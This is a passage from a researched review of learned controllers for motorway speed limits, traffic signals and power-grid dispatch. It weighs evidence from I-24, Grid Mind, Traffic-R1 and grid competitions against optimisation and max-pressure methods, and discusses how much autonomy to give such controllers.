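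This seriously weakens the claim that a bad output reduces only efficiency. The guards prevent erratic sequences of limits, but none requires a warning where traffic has stopped ahead, and warning drivers is the system's main safety function. The guards also depend on the same radar as the policy. If a faulty unit reported light, fast traffic where there was a standing queue, the policy would probably set a limit of 70 and the speed-matching guard would allow it. Supporters can reply that drivers had no such warnings before the signs existed, so a missed one leaves them no worse off than on an ordinary motorway. That is fair as long as drivers haven't come to rely on the signs.

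The accuracy of the warnings is therefore a more useful measure. Four miles of the road have 276 cameras that track individual vehicles, and the researchers used them to study 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. Whenever traffic between two signs fell below 30 mph, the sign before the slow traffic should have shown 30. Under the learned policy, it did so 88.6% of the time. The older rule-based algorithm, which ran on the same radar data without controlling the signs, would have done so 74.4% of the time. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% for the learned policy and 1.7% for the older algorithm.

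This is the best evidence for the policy itself, because both algorithms faced the same traffic on the same days. It also shows that about one warning in nine was missing. Better sensing would help, since the policy's score rose to 94% when it used camera data instead of radar data. The choice of data also affects the evaluation, because the policy appeared to give 98% of the warnings it should have when judged by the radar data alone.

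The policy also reacted faster to unexpected congestion, with an average delay of under a minute, compared with just over two minutes for the older rules. The traffic centre's records lagged by more than nine minutes, but staff have to log an incident before it appears there, whereas a sign only has to react to slow traffic. Some staff now treat a lowered speed limit at an unusual time or place as an alarm and check the nearby cameras. They are supervising the road more than they are supervising the policy, and a queue that the policy missed would not raise this alarm.

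### Whether the system reduced crashes

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report that the system cut the crash rate by 26%. However, their results table and Castro and Barbour's report both show that crashes fell by 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, when the signs were active (showing less than the maximum). When the signs were inactive, crashes rose by 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5 a month. Both sources compare the year before the signs went live on 20 June 2023 with the year after.

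The 26% matches the sum of these two changes, although the paper doesn't explain where it comes from. If crashes with inactive signs are a fair guide to what would have happened anyway, the reduction is about 24%. But total crashes in this dataset barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6%. Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier crash, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month, an encouraging result but one based on small numbers.

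None of these figures isolates the learned policy. It controlled the signs for only about three and a half months of the "after" year, and the older rules did so for the rest. Castro and Barbour also give police-reported crashes for each phase of the project, compared with the average for the same dates in earlier years:

| Period | What set the limits | All primary crashes | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
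| 20 June to 17 September 2023 | Rules | 448 → 369 (−18%) | 198 → 164 (−17%) |
| 18 September 2023 to end of February 2024 | Rules, in the new software | 827 → 822 (−1%) | 359 → 359 (0%) |
| 9 March to 31 December 2024 | Learned policy | 1,528 → 1,283 (−16%) | 662 → 510 (−23%) |

The learned policy's period looks much better than the winter before it, but only about as good as the first summer, when rules set the limits. Rear-end crashes, which warnings should prevent most directly, fell the most under the learned policy. Serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30 in that period and fatal ones fell from 9 to 8, but both changes are small enough to be chance. Westbound journeys took 23.5 minutes instead of 21.9, perhaps because of heavier traffic, so the large mobility gain in the simulations did not show up as shorter trips.

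Neighbouring motorways provide a better comparison for the project as a whole. Over the same year, total crashes rose by about 19% on Interstate 65 and 9% on Interstate 40. This suggests that something on I-24 helped, but the project also brought lane-control signs, new cameras and better coordination between agencies. The transport department chose not to switch the system off for comparison because it didn't want to deprive drivers of the benefits. Alternating weekly between the old rules and the learned policy would have kept the signs working and separated the policy's effect from that of the other changes.

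Later publications have added little evidence. *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, Gigax's note for the first anniversary in March 2025, counts 70 million decisions and 55 million trips, and gives the crash reduction as 14% instead of 26%. Castro and Barbour's report of July 2025 still describes the system as deployed for full-time use. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (posted July 2026) credits the deployment with the 14% reduction, but a before-and-after comparison can't support that claim. The report's data end in December 2024, and it doesn't state whether the learned policy still sets the speed limits.

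### Grid Mind and the control of voltage

The nearest equivalent on the grid is Grid Mind, a voltage controller from GEIRI North America, a research institute in California. China's State Grid paid for the work, and its Jiangsu company contributed ideas. Automatic regulators on each generator hold its voltage close to a set point. Operators adjust the set points when conditions change, usually using tables that engineers prepared for expected worst cases. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted a policy that would respond to the grid's actual state instead.

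The policy receives the voltages across the network and the power flows on its lines and transformers. It picks a voltage set point for each generator from five values between 95% and 105% of the nominal voltage. A simulator calculates the new voltages, and if any is still outside that range, the policy tries again. The score for each case is the average reward per attempt, so it is highest when the policy solves the problem in one attempt.

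Diao and colleagues trained their voltage-control policy on a standard test network with 14 connection points and five generators. They generated 10,000 cases in which demand varied by up to 20% either way, and another 10,000 in which one of four lines was also out of service. After several hundred cases with line failures, the policy usually corrected the voltages in a single step.

The task was easier than it sounds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) re-examined the experiment and found that voltage on this network never falls too low, even at the highest demand. The problem was that the initial set points of three generators were too high. The policy had learned just two combinations of set points, and one or the other worked in every scenario. An engineer could have listed both combinations, so the experiment doesn't show that the policy can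 adapt to changing conditions.

It is also unclear how far Grid Mind was meant to act alone. Shi and Wang (2019) call it "autonomous grid dispatch and control" in a slide presentation, *Grid Mind*, and a project page by one of the developers, also titled *Grid Mind*, describes a closed-loop agent that supports grid operators. But in the design that Diao and colleagues published, operators verify each action before it takes effect, which makes it an advisory tool. Their results come entirely from simulation. They report no live operation in Jiangsu and no measurement by anyone outside the project, so the paper is not evidence that a learned controller can safely control a real grid's voltages by itself.

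Fixed limits would also be harder to enforce on a power grid than on I-24. A speed-limit guard only has to compare a few numbers from neighbouring signs. Changing one generator's set point shifts voltages and flows across the network, so a guard would have to recalculate them all before allowing the change, and the check would be only as accurate as the guard's model of the grid.

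## The view that grids and cities will need controllers that run without people

The learned controller on I-24 makes one kind of decision, and staff still handle crashes and lane closures. Some engineers expect that software will have to handle nearly all routine operation and most disturbances, while people set the goals and deal with rare events. Most of these engineers work on power grids, and their main reasons are the number of devices and the speed of failures.

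### Millions of devices and a few seconds

The San Francisco Bay Area has about 4.5 million electricity customers. If each had solar panels, a battery, an electric car, a smart thermostat and controllable lighting, the grid would have 10 to 20 million devices to coordinate, according to *Autonomous Energy Systems* (2024) from NREL, the US Energy Department's renewable energy laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR). An operator who spent one second on each device would need roughly four to eight months to get through them once. The device count is a high estimate because few customers own all five, but even a tenth as many would be far too many to dispatch by hand.

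Benjamin Kroposki, whose alarm tool for control rooms asks operators to approve each step, has also promoted the more ambitious idea of a grid that delivers electricity without an operator, which he describes in Microgrid Knowledge's *The Quick-Thinking, Self-Driving Energy Grid of the Future*. He told Utility Dive that the laboratory's concept was about "controlling hundreds of millions of different kinds of devices in real time". Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work at a Chinese grid company, start from the same problem. In *Scalable Power Dispatch Automation Methods Based on Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that the uncertain output of many small sources puts real-time dispatch under severe strain.

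The argument from speed is that people may react too slowly after a failure. The N-1 rule normally limits two 100-megawatt lines that feed one town to 50 megawatts each, so that either can carry the full load if the other fails. If software could reliably relieve the remaining line after a failure, for example by discharging batteries in the town, both could normally carry more. *Systematisierung der Autonomiestufen in der Netzbetriebsführung*, a 2020 paper from the German electrical engineering association VDE, calls this curative operation. It would reduce the need to build new lines, but it needs faster reactions and therefore more automation. It would also make grid safety depend on the software working at the moment of failure. Some disturbances leave people no time to react, as in the final seconds of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

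Supporters add that experienced operators are retiring. VDE makes a related point about cost, and one of its aims for automation is to limit staff numbers as the workload grows. It also expects human error to become more likely as operation gets more complex. The staffing argument seems weaker than the other two. A company that is short of operators can train more, and operators who rarely act get less practice for the emergencies the software hands back to them.

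### From four homes to a region

NREL's design handles the large number of devices by dividing the grid into small clusters that each manage their own devices. Higher layers coordinate the clusters, so no central computer has to receive every measurement. NLR's *Large Scale Experiments Demonstrate Advanced Controls for Autonomous Energy Systems* reports that several layers were enough to manage a very large set of devices in laboratory experiments. The researcher Xinyang Zhou expects the improved algorithms to let utilities install the technology with "far less labor".

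The field evidence in NREL's 2024 paper is much smaller. The cooperative Holy Cross Energy tested one of the algorithms for three days in four western Colorado homes with solar panels, batteries, car chargers and controllable heating and hot water. The algorithm was meant to keep the net power drawn through the homes' two transformers close to zero while holding voltage within its allowed range. NREL also describes work with utilities in Detroit and the American South, but those projects were still being developed or evaluated. It acknowledges that no commercial product could yet manage millions of devices in real time.

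The main algorithm in this research is an optimiser, which repeatedly calculates settings that meet a written objective within written limits rather than learning by trial and error. Machine learning has a supporting role, such as estimating voltages where meters are missing. The research therefore supports wide automation more than learned control. National Grid has taken a smaller step toward automation in Massachusetts. Its *Improving our Capabilities in Smarter, Cost Effective DER Dispatch* describes a tool launched in late 2025 that combines load forecasts, the limits of local lines and the capabilities of customers' devices into dispatch plans.

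### Six levels of grid autonomy

VDE's paper adapts the familiar levels of self-driving cars to grid operation:

| Level | Who does what | Examples in use in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff choose settings and apply them by remote control | Remote switching, calling up slower reserves |
| 1 | Software gives staff information or proposals, and staff decide | N-1 calculations, redispatch proposals |
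| 2 | Staff start a function, which then runs without further approval | Switching sequences, load shedding on instruction |
| 3 | A function starts by itself under conditions that staff set in advance | Protection relays, frequency control, automatic load shedding |
| 4 | Software runs normal operation and common faults, and staff help with rare events | None |
| 5 | People set goals and rules and start the system, with no operator | None |

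The scale ranks functions by how much they need people, regardless of how engineers built the software. A relay with very simple logic is at level 3, while TenneT's GridOptions, which searches huge numbers of switching plans, would be at level 1. A trained policy could be at either level.

VDE also thought that by 2030, calling up slower reserves could move from level 0 to level 3, and congestion management from level 1 to level 3. Software would then choose redispatch and topology switching for a congested line and carry them out without approval, at least some of the time. VDE expected many functions to reach level 3 by the 2030s, but its medium-term goal for functions that involve several grid companies was only level 2. It wanted a fallback in every case, which could be a safe operating state, a duplicate system or a trained person, and with the last of these the grid would still need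 staff who are ready to take over.

Even organisations that want more automation often want to keep the operator. In VDE's *Better management of complexity in the power grid with AI* (2025), its managing director for power engineering, Ralf Petri, says that AI in control rooms is "not about losing control". The RTE researchers Marot and colleagues compared their proposed assistant with a similar scale of automation from other industries, which ends in "unattended operation". They wanted the assistant to leave operators in control and strengthen their expertise.

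### AI dispatchers in China

The closest thing to a learned grid dispatcher in live use is a pilot in Xinchang County, in China's Zhejiang province. The provincial branch of State Grid, the company that runs most of China's grid, trained a dispatch agent with reinforcement learning. On 12 June 2026, solar output surged and power began flowing backwards from local lines towards the higher-voltage grid. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that the agent ordered hydropower units to stop and changed how two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines operated, which ended the reverse flow.

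Xinhua doesn't mention whether a person approved those commands or what would have blocked a bad one. If no one approved them, the learned controller was making decisions that dispatchers normally make. Xinhua also reports that the local rate of renewable energy use rose by about 32% in a year, but without a comparison area, nobody can tell how much of that came from the agent.

Another State Grid system, Qihang, has less authority, although the company's branch in Jiaxing, also in Zhejiang, calls it a "virtual chief dispatcher". Qihang detects anomalies, makes automated phone calls and prepares work orders. China Daily (2025) reports that when a line tripped a few hours after a typhoon made landfall in July 2025, a human dispatcher dealt with the fault with Qihang's help. The company says dispatchers in a pilot spent 30% less time looking up information. On VDE's scale, Qihang mostly belongs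 at level 1.

The country's other large grid company, China Southern Power Grid, has demonstrated an agent that drafts plans for local networks. According to the company's press release (China Southern Power Grid, 2026), the agent produced a planning report in ten minutes, including risk assessments and suggested grid layouts. That could save engineers a lot of work, but dispatch is a different task. China's government wants more pilots. The National Energy Administration's *关于发布“人工智能+”能源高价值场景清单和组织开展试点申报工作的通知* (2026), a notice on AI in energy, lists 51 priority uses and invites companies to apply to run pilots.

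Western governments are mostly at the planning stage too. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science and energy, funds tools for managing grid operations and speeding up studies of new grid connections. Larson (2026) writes in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that some of the tools will support operators in real time, which implies that the operators stay. In Britain, the terms of reference for a government review, *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025), raise "the prospect of autonomous grids". The review, *AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2025), calls for clear governance as autonomy increases.

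### Agents that read procedures and write plans

Some researchers hope that agents built on large language models will handle situations that a trained policy can't. The I-24 policy takes five numbers and returns one of five speed limits. A language-model agent can read an operating procedure or an alarm message, write a plan, test it with a power-flow program, and revise it based on the result. It can therefore use information that nobody thought to turn into a numerical input. *Large language model based power dispatch agent* (2026), which Guangdong Power Grid helped fund, explores what such agents could do in dispatch. Real deployments are more modest. The German science news service idw reported in 2025 that three large distribution companies were evaluating an agent-based assistant for their control rooms.

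This flexibility makes the agent much harder to bound. Engineers can list all five outputs of the I-24 policy and write a rule for each. An agent that can operate 100 circuit breakers and write ten-step plans has 10²⁰ possible plans, not counting generator or battery settings. A guard would have to simulate each plan as a whole, because a series of individually permitted steps can still end in an unsafe arrangement. The inputs are open-ended too, so a misread procedure or a forged message could change what the agent does.

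*Assured autonomy* (2025) argues that checking a generative model's output afterwards is too weak a safeguard for power grids. It calls for control that is "deterministic, certifiable, and constraint-preserving by construction", together with stress tests that search for catastrophic conditions. A second language model might help with the checking. In *Power system operational reliability evaluation with retrieval-augmented generation enhanced large language model*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues use a language model to evaluate dispatch, because checking against operating rules relies heavily on dispatchers' expertise, which makes it inefficient and limits its accuracy. But a language model can also misread a rule, so it would not provide the certainty *Assured autonomy* requires.

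### Traffic-R1 and its ten junctions

An engineer can also bound a language model by letting it choose only from a short list. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for traffic signals in *Traffic-R1*. Their three-billion-parameter model reads a written description of the queues at a junction and any incident nearby, writes out its reasoning, and picks one of four signal phases: straight-ahead traffic or left turns, on either the north–south or the east–west road. The model can still choose a poor phase, but it can't invent one with conflicting greens. In simulation, the chosen phase gets 15 seconds of green, then three of yellow and two of red.

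Training began with 3,000 traffic scenarios. For each one, a base model suggested a phase, a simulator tested it, and two traffic experts accepted or corrected it. The model being trained then wrote several answers to each scenario and earned a reward for matching the experts' choice and following the required format. Training compared each answer's reward with the average for that scenario. If one answer out of four scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful answer becomes more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each of the others becomes less likely, with a weight of 0.25. The experts supplied no reasoning, so the model had to develop its own.

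In the second stage, the model controlled 16 simulated junctions, with rewards based on queues and waiting times. The training divided the reward for a whole run equally among its decisions, so a poor decision in a good run got as much credit as a good one. Only comparing many runs can separate good decisions from poor ones. Neighbouring junctions took turns to act, so each could send the next a written message before it decided.

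On five simulated traffic datasets, average journeys were between 1.5% and 7% shorter than under MaxPressure, a simple rule that gives green to the movement with the greatest build-up of traffic. Zou and colleagues also tested the model on 200 written descriptions of incidents, where it matched the traffic managers' response 85% of the time. Two much larger general-purpose models scored 88% and 93%. Some of the expected answers are debatable. The expected answer for a crash in the eastbound lane is green for east–west traffic, but for cars that have spun out in the westbound lane it is green for north–south.

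Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026) state in their abstract that Traffic-R1 "now manages signals affecting over 55,000 drivers daily". In the appendix to the 2025 version, however, they describe a more limited arrangement at ten junctions in an unnamed Chinese city, and call fully online control "infeasible" because of regulation and safety requirements. Most of the model's work is advisory. For routine traffic, a separate program forecasts the next day's flows, Traffic-R1 drafts a timing plan, and human experts review and approve it. The model makes immediate changes only during incidents, under expert supervision.

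The city alternated weekly between Traffic-R1 and manual control for six weeks, which is a better design than a simple before-and-after comparison. In weekday evening peaks, the average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3 and the longest from 50.3 to 48.1. Staff time fell from over two hours a day to a little over half an hour. But the comparison was with manual control, so it doesn't show that the model beats a good adaptive system such as SCOOT. Zou and colleagues also don't report how often the experts changed its plans. Three of the seven authors list the technology company PCITECH as an affiliation, so outside replication would be valuable.

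### The layers that are already automatic

Critics of wide autonomy object that relays, governors and automatic load shedding already make the decisions for which people are too slow. Load shedding can disconnect up to half of the load, according to VDE. Replacing the simple, testable logic of these systems with a neural network, they argue, would bring little gain and make the systems harder to verify.

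Supporters can accept all of this and still argue that some problems are too fast or too numerous for people and too interconnected for a local rule. The fast devices mostly use local measurements and are there to limit damage. None of them can work out which of ten thousand batteries should discharge to relieve a line, and load shedding protects the grid by cutting power to some customers. Automatic generation control already coordinates generators faster than people could, but it corrects only one number for a whole area.

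This is a good reply, and it establishes a need for more automation, but not that the automation should be learned. NREL's work on the gap relies mainly on optimisation. The case for a learned controller would be stronger for a task where an optimiser is too slow or nobody has a good enough model of the network to optimise. Wide deployment also adds a danger, because a flawed policy on a million batteries could make them all charge at once, whereas a faulty governor affects one generator. Dividing the grid into clusters would not prevent this if every cluster ran the same policy.

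## The view that proven optimisation and rules should keep the decision

Some engineers accept software that acts without approval but want an optimiser or a written rule to choose the action, because its limits are explicit and an auditor can retrace each decision. Some of these methods also have mathematical proofs.

Auditing is already a practical problem. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards which information an AI system had used or why it acted as it did.

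### Dispatch as a mathematical problem

Hajiesmaili, Cai and Mallada (2017), in *Understanding the Inefficiency of Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch*, write the dispatch problem in a simplified form. Each location i on the grid has a generator that produces qᵢ megawatts at a cost of αᵢ per megawatt-hour, and customers there use dᵢ megawatts. The solver looks for the outputs that

minimise α₁q₁ + α₂q₂ + … + αₙqₙ

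while satisfying three sets of constraints:

- power balance: q₁ + … + qₙ = d₁ + … + dₙ
- generator limits: 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ Qᵢ for every generator i
- line limits: −Fₑ ≤ Hₑ₁(q₁ − d₁) + … + Hₑₙ(qₙ − dₙ) ≤ Fₑ for every line e

Qᵢ is the generator's capacity and Fₑ is the line's. The factor Hₑᵢ comes from the physics of the network and gives the flow on line e for each megawatt fed in at location i.

The N-1 rule adds more constraints of the same type. Engineers remove one line from the model, recalculate the factors H, and write the limits for the remaining lines. They repeat this for every line, and a single set of outputs must satisfy all the limits. For a grid with m lines, this adds 2m(m − 1) constraints, which is 4 for two lines and almost 200 million for 10,000.

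Suppose the two 100-megawatt lines from the earlier example connect a distant plant to a town that needs 150 megawatts. Power costs $20 per megawatt-hour from the distant plant and $50 from the town's own plant. Without the N-1 rule, the distant plant supplies everything for $3,000 an hour. With the rule, the two lines together may carry only 100 megawatts, because either line must be able to carry the full flow if the other fails. The town's plant supplies the other 50 megawatts, and the total cost rises to $4,500 an hour. Hajiesmaili and colleagues call the ratio of these costs, here 1.5, the price of security.

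Anyone can check that no permitted dispatch is cheaper. If the distant plant supplies x megawatts, the total cost is 20x + 50(150 − x), or 7,500 − 30x. Since x can be at most 100, the cost is at least 4,500. Solvers produce the same kind of proof for linear problems with millions of variables by giving one multiplier for each constraint. The multiplier for the line limit here is 30, the amount that one more megawatt of secure line capacity would save each hour.

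### When no answer satisfies every limit

If the town's plant could produce only 30 megawatts, at most 130 megawatts would reach the town, and no dispatch would meet all the constraints. The solver would then return an infeasibility status instead of a dispatch. This is less misleading than a plausible wrong answer, but the control room operators would still need instructions.

Engineers therefore often let the solver break some constraints in return for a high penalty. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, set the penalty at $12,533 per megawatt-hour of unserved demand. At that rate, the solver in the example would leave 20 megawatts unserved and add about $250,000 an hour to the cost. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) describes a formulation that treats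 post-failure line limits the same way.

This weakens the claim that an optimiser guarantees the limits. If the total penalty for exceeding the N-1 limit by one megawatt were below $30 an hour, the solver would exceed it to save money. An auditor has to read the penalties as well as the constraints, though both are at least written down.

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control extends this approach to decisions whose effects build up over time. The controller measures the present state x₀, such as the charge in a battery or the queues at a junction. A model, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), predicts how the state will change under a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …. An optimiser finds the sequence with the lowest total predicted cost that keeps every predicted state within its limits. The controller carries out only the first action, then measures and optimises again, so new measurements correct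 earlier errors. It might keep a battery full at four o'clock, for example, because the model predicts an overloaded line at six. The Chattanooga trial set green times by this method. In traffic, the method's main weakness is the forecast. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that predictions of demand and turning movements become less reliable as the network grows or the controller looks further ahead.

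### Max-pressure control at one junction

Max-pressure control needs no forecast of demand. Researchers adapted it from a 1992 method for sending data through radio networks. At regular intervals, each junction compares the queue for every movement with the queues on the road that the movement leads to:

weight = vehicles waiting − average queue on the road ahead

The average takes account of where drivers go next. Suppose 18 eastbound vehicles are waiting, and at the next junction 20 are waiting to go straight on and 10 to turn. If 60% of arriving drivers go straight on and 40% turn, the average is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16, and the weight is 18 − 16 = 2. The controller multiplies each weight by the movement's discharge rate, the number of vehicles per second that can leave on green. It adds up the results for each signal phase to get that phase's pressure, then gives green to the phase with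 the highest pressure.

| Movement | Waiting | Average queue ahead | Weight | Discharge rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbound | 18 | 16 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Westbound | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Northbound | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Southbound | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The north–south phase gets the green because its pressure is 5.2, compared with 4.0 for the east–west phase. More vehicles are waiting on the east–west road (28, compared with 15), but most of the eastbound ones would only have joined another queue. If a driver complains about the red light, an engineer can redo this calculation by hand from the recorded queues.

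### The stability theorem and its assumptions

In 2013 Pravin Varaiya proved that max-pressure control keeps a network of traffic signals stable, meaning that the long-run average of all queues in the network stays below some finite number. This holds at any level of demand that some signal timing could serve with a little capacity to spare. Junctions can run max-pressure without demand figures or instructions from a central computer.

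The proof uses the sum of the squared queue lengths. Under max-pressure, the expected change in this sum at each step is at most k − ε|X|, where |X| measures the overall size of the queues and k and ε are positive constants. Once |X| exceeds k/ε, the sum tends to fall, so the queues can't keep growing. As demand approaches the network's capacity, ε shrinks and the bound on the average queue can become very large.

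The theorem assumes that queues take up no space, that vehicles reach the next queue immediately and that each turning movement has its own queue. It also assumes that the average turning proportions are known and constant. None of these assumptions holds fully on real streets. The first causes the most serious problem, because a full road blocks the junction behind it. Al Asif and colleagues describe a version that weights vehicles by their position. The theorem still holds for this version on roads of limited length, but only if there is unlimited room for queues at the edge of the network.

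Stability also doesn't guarantee short delays. A single car on a side street creates little pressure and could wait a long time unless engineers add a maximum red time. Al Asif and colleagues review a simulation of 33 junctions in which a delay-based version of max-pressure cut total travel time by 8.2% when it ran at every junction, but by 10.4% when it ran at only eight well-chosen junctions, with fixed plans at the rest.

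Field experience is limited as well. A version based on travel times reduced travel times by about 4% compared with fixed timing at one junction in Jerusalem, and there have been few other trials. SCOOT and MOVA have been used for decades, but the theorem doesn't cover them. For traffic signals, then, the proof and the long experience that supporters of established methods can cite apply to different systems.

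### Learned help for a solver

Many people who prefer optimisers accept learned software in a supporting role, most often for forecasting. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) lists better forecasts among the uses of AI at PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, but rules out autonomous operation.

A learned demand forecast supplies the values of d in the dispatch problem. The solver respects every limit for the forecast demand, which may differ from actual demand. If the town in the example uses 170 megawatts instead of 150 and its own plant doesn't raise its output, the lines carry 120 megawatts and the town is no longer secure against losing a line. A wrong forecast can therefore cause a breach even though the solver chooses every action. *Learning-Augmented Power System Operations* (2025) recommends judging forecasts by the decisions they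 lead to as well as by their accuracy.

Learned software can also give the solver a starting point. This matters most for unit commitment, the decision about which power stations to switch on and when. Pramita and O'Sullivan's test problem, based on the Irish grid, covers 51 generators over 72 hours, which makes 3,672 on-or-off decisions. The solver tracks the cost of the cheapest schedule found so far and a proven lower bound on the cost of any schedule. It finishes when the two are equal. If it runs out of time first, the difference between them is the most money a better schedule could save.

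A suggested schedule gives the solver something to improve on but removes no options, so a bad suggestion can waste time without making an unsafe schedule acceptable. The benefit is limited because the solver spends most of its time raising the lower bound, which a suggestion doesn't help much with. In Pramita and O'Sullivan's tests, learned starting points made the solver only 1.1 to 1.2 times faster. They also improved the schedules it found within 100 seconds, from an average of 2.4% above the best known cost to 0.07% with the best policy, but a simple rule that switches on the cheapest plants first did almost as well, at 0.10%. Results vary between systems. *Large-scale Grid Optimization* (Pandey, Almassalkhi and Chevalier, 2023) cites speed gains of 30–40% from starting points on the grid of MISO, an operator in the central United States.

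The solver runs much faster if the learned software makes some of the decisions. Pramita and O'Sullivan fixed a generator as off in any hour when their policy gave it less than a 0.1% probability of running. This settled 59% of the decisions and made the solver 3.8 times faster, at an average cost 0.10% above the best known. With a threshold of 5%, the solver was 8.5 times faster and the average excess cost was 0.25%, but the worst-case excess cost rose from 1.1% to 5.5%.

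*Learning to Fix* (Fritz, Makrides and colleagues, 2026) sets separate thresholds for each generator, based on how much a wrong decision would cost. The approach won a 2025 competition run by EPRI, an American electricity research institute. In the version reported in most detail, the solver ran 20.8 times faster on average and costs were 0.48% above the optimum. It found a feasible schedule in 99.81% of test cases. In the other cases, about one in 500, an operator could release the fixed decisions and solve the full problem, but would lose the time saved.

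Pramita and O'Sullivan conclude that RL is most useful "alongside, rather than instead of" mathematical optimisation. But once a policy has settled 59% of the decisions, it's hard to say that the solver still decides. The solver enforces power balance and generator limits, but it proves lowest cost only among schedules that match the policy's choices. Both studies also leave out the power lines, so they don't show how settling decisions this way affects N-1 security.

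Traffic engineers can divide the work similarly, using learned software to estimate turning proportions or tune parameters while the max-pressure rule picks the phase. Al Asif and colleagues warn that if a trained policy picks the phase instead, the stability theorem no longer applies automatically, even if the policy's reward was based on pressure.

### Wrong models, slow solvers and old plans

Critics object that a proof about a model applies to the real grid only to the extent that the model is accurate. Van der Sar and colleagues note that the linear version of the dispatch problem ignores voltage limits, so a dispatch could satisfy every constraint and still leave voltages too low. Supporters reply that operators check for this separately. Pandey and colleagues explain that operators run the scheduling software alongside a security analysis based on a fuller model of the grid. But they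 also cite a US regulator's estimate that combining the two steps could save billions of dollars.

Supporters also point out that most policies learn in simulators, which are models too. An engineer can find a wrong line limit in an optimiser and correct it, but can't easily tell how a simulator's error has affected a policy. This argument is weaker when a policy learns from field data, or when nobody has a good model to give the optimiser.

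Exact methods can also be too slow. Pandey and colleagues describe a US government competition with problems of up to 900 million continuous variables and 250 million discrete ones. *DeepOPF* (2019) replaces the solver with a neural network because N-1 dispatch takes too long on large grids. But a solver rarely needs all the N-1 constraints at once. *Changes in Cascading Failure Risk with Generator Dispatch Method* (2013) starts without them and adds outage constraints step by step until the dispatch meets the full N-1 rule, which takes far less calculation. Topology switching is harder, because each switch adds a yes-or-no choice, and an exact search may not finish in time when a line is already overloaded.

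The complaint that tuned plans become outdated applies mainly to traffic. Fixed signal plans get steadily worse, and Anderson, Pumir and colleagues (2018), in *Stability and implementation of a cycle-based max pressure controller*, add that existing adaptive systems need either lengthy tuning at each location or expensive central communications. Max-pressure avoids much of this because it has no plan to update. In a simulation in *PointQ model of an arterial network* (2015), where 270 vehicles an hour left a motorway for a nearby main road, queues totalled about 75 vehicles under max-pressure and about 200 under the old fixed plan. Max-pressure still depends on turning proportions and discharge rates, which also change over the years. Engineers can update those with a new traffic count, whereas a policy trained on outdated traffic may need retraining and retesting.

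## Do learned controllers outperform well-tuned conventional ones?

If a learned controller performs no better than the system it replaces, and is no cheaper to run, there is little reason to accept the extra risk of using it. Researchers and companies have reported many large gains, but their significance depends on what the controller was compared with, whether it was tested in a simulator or on a real network, and who measured the results. Learned controllers have outperformed good conventional ones in some traffic simulations. There is much less evidence from real streets, and grid researchers have rarely compared learned controllers with strong conventional ones.

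### How the grid competitions keep score

Much of the grid evidence comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions started by RTE that ran from 2019 to 2023. Entrants submitted a program, usually called an agent, which operated a simulated grid in Grid2Op. At each five-minute step, the agent could switch lines, rearrange a substation or, in some rounds, redispatch power plants. It could also simulate an action before taking it, using imperfect forecasts. Grid2Op then recalculated the power flows with new demand and weather.

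*Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules of a 2020 round. A line disconnects automatically after three overloaded steps, and a simulated opponent disconnects other lines at almost random moments. The score runs from −100 to 100. An agent that fails at once gets −100, one that lasts as long as a do-nothing agent gets 0, and one that completes every scenario gets 80. The last 20 points are for keeping costs low.

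Researchers more often report survival, the share of steps that the agent completes before the grid fails to meet demand or splits into disconnected parts. In Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues' *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark built with RTE and other grid operators, a full run lasts 8,064 steps, or 28 days, so an agent whose grid fails after a week scores 25%.

Survival is a weak measure of security. An agent could run the two 100-megawatt lines from the earlier example at 60 megawatts each for the whole month and score 100%, as long as neither line failed. A real operator who did this would be breaking the N-1 rule the entire time. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that random line failures are no substitute for checking every possible failure.

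### Search and rules in the winning agents

Successful agents combine learned policies with extensive search and hand-written rules. The simplest rule is to do nothing while every line is well below its limit. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trace this rule to the 2019 competition winner and report that every later solution has used it. They also report that expert systems with no reinforcement learning have finished in the top three several times.

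Most of the steps in developing the runner-up in the 2020 round came before RL training. Whenever a line came close to its limit, a program simulated all 66,918 possible substation changes and recorded the best one. The developer kept the 208 changes recorded most often. A rule-based agent then chose among those, and a neural network learned to copy its choices. RL training started from that network.

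Lehna and colleagues, who include staff of TenneT and RTE, used this design to measure how much the learning contributed. They changed the rule-based agent to prefer arrangements that would stay within limits if a line failed, and to restore the original arrangement once loads fell. These changes raised its performance by 27%. It then did about as well as the RL agent with the same improvements, although the RL agent needed less computation. On this grid, RL mainly made the agent faster, which could still be valuable on a large grid, where simulating every option takes too long.

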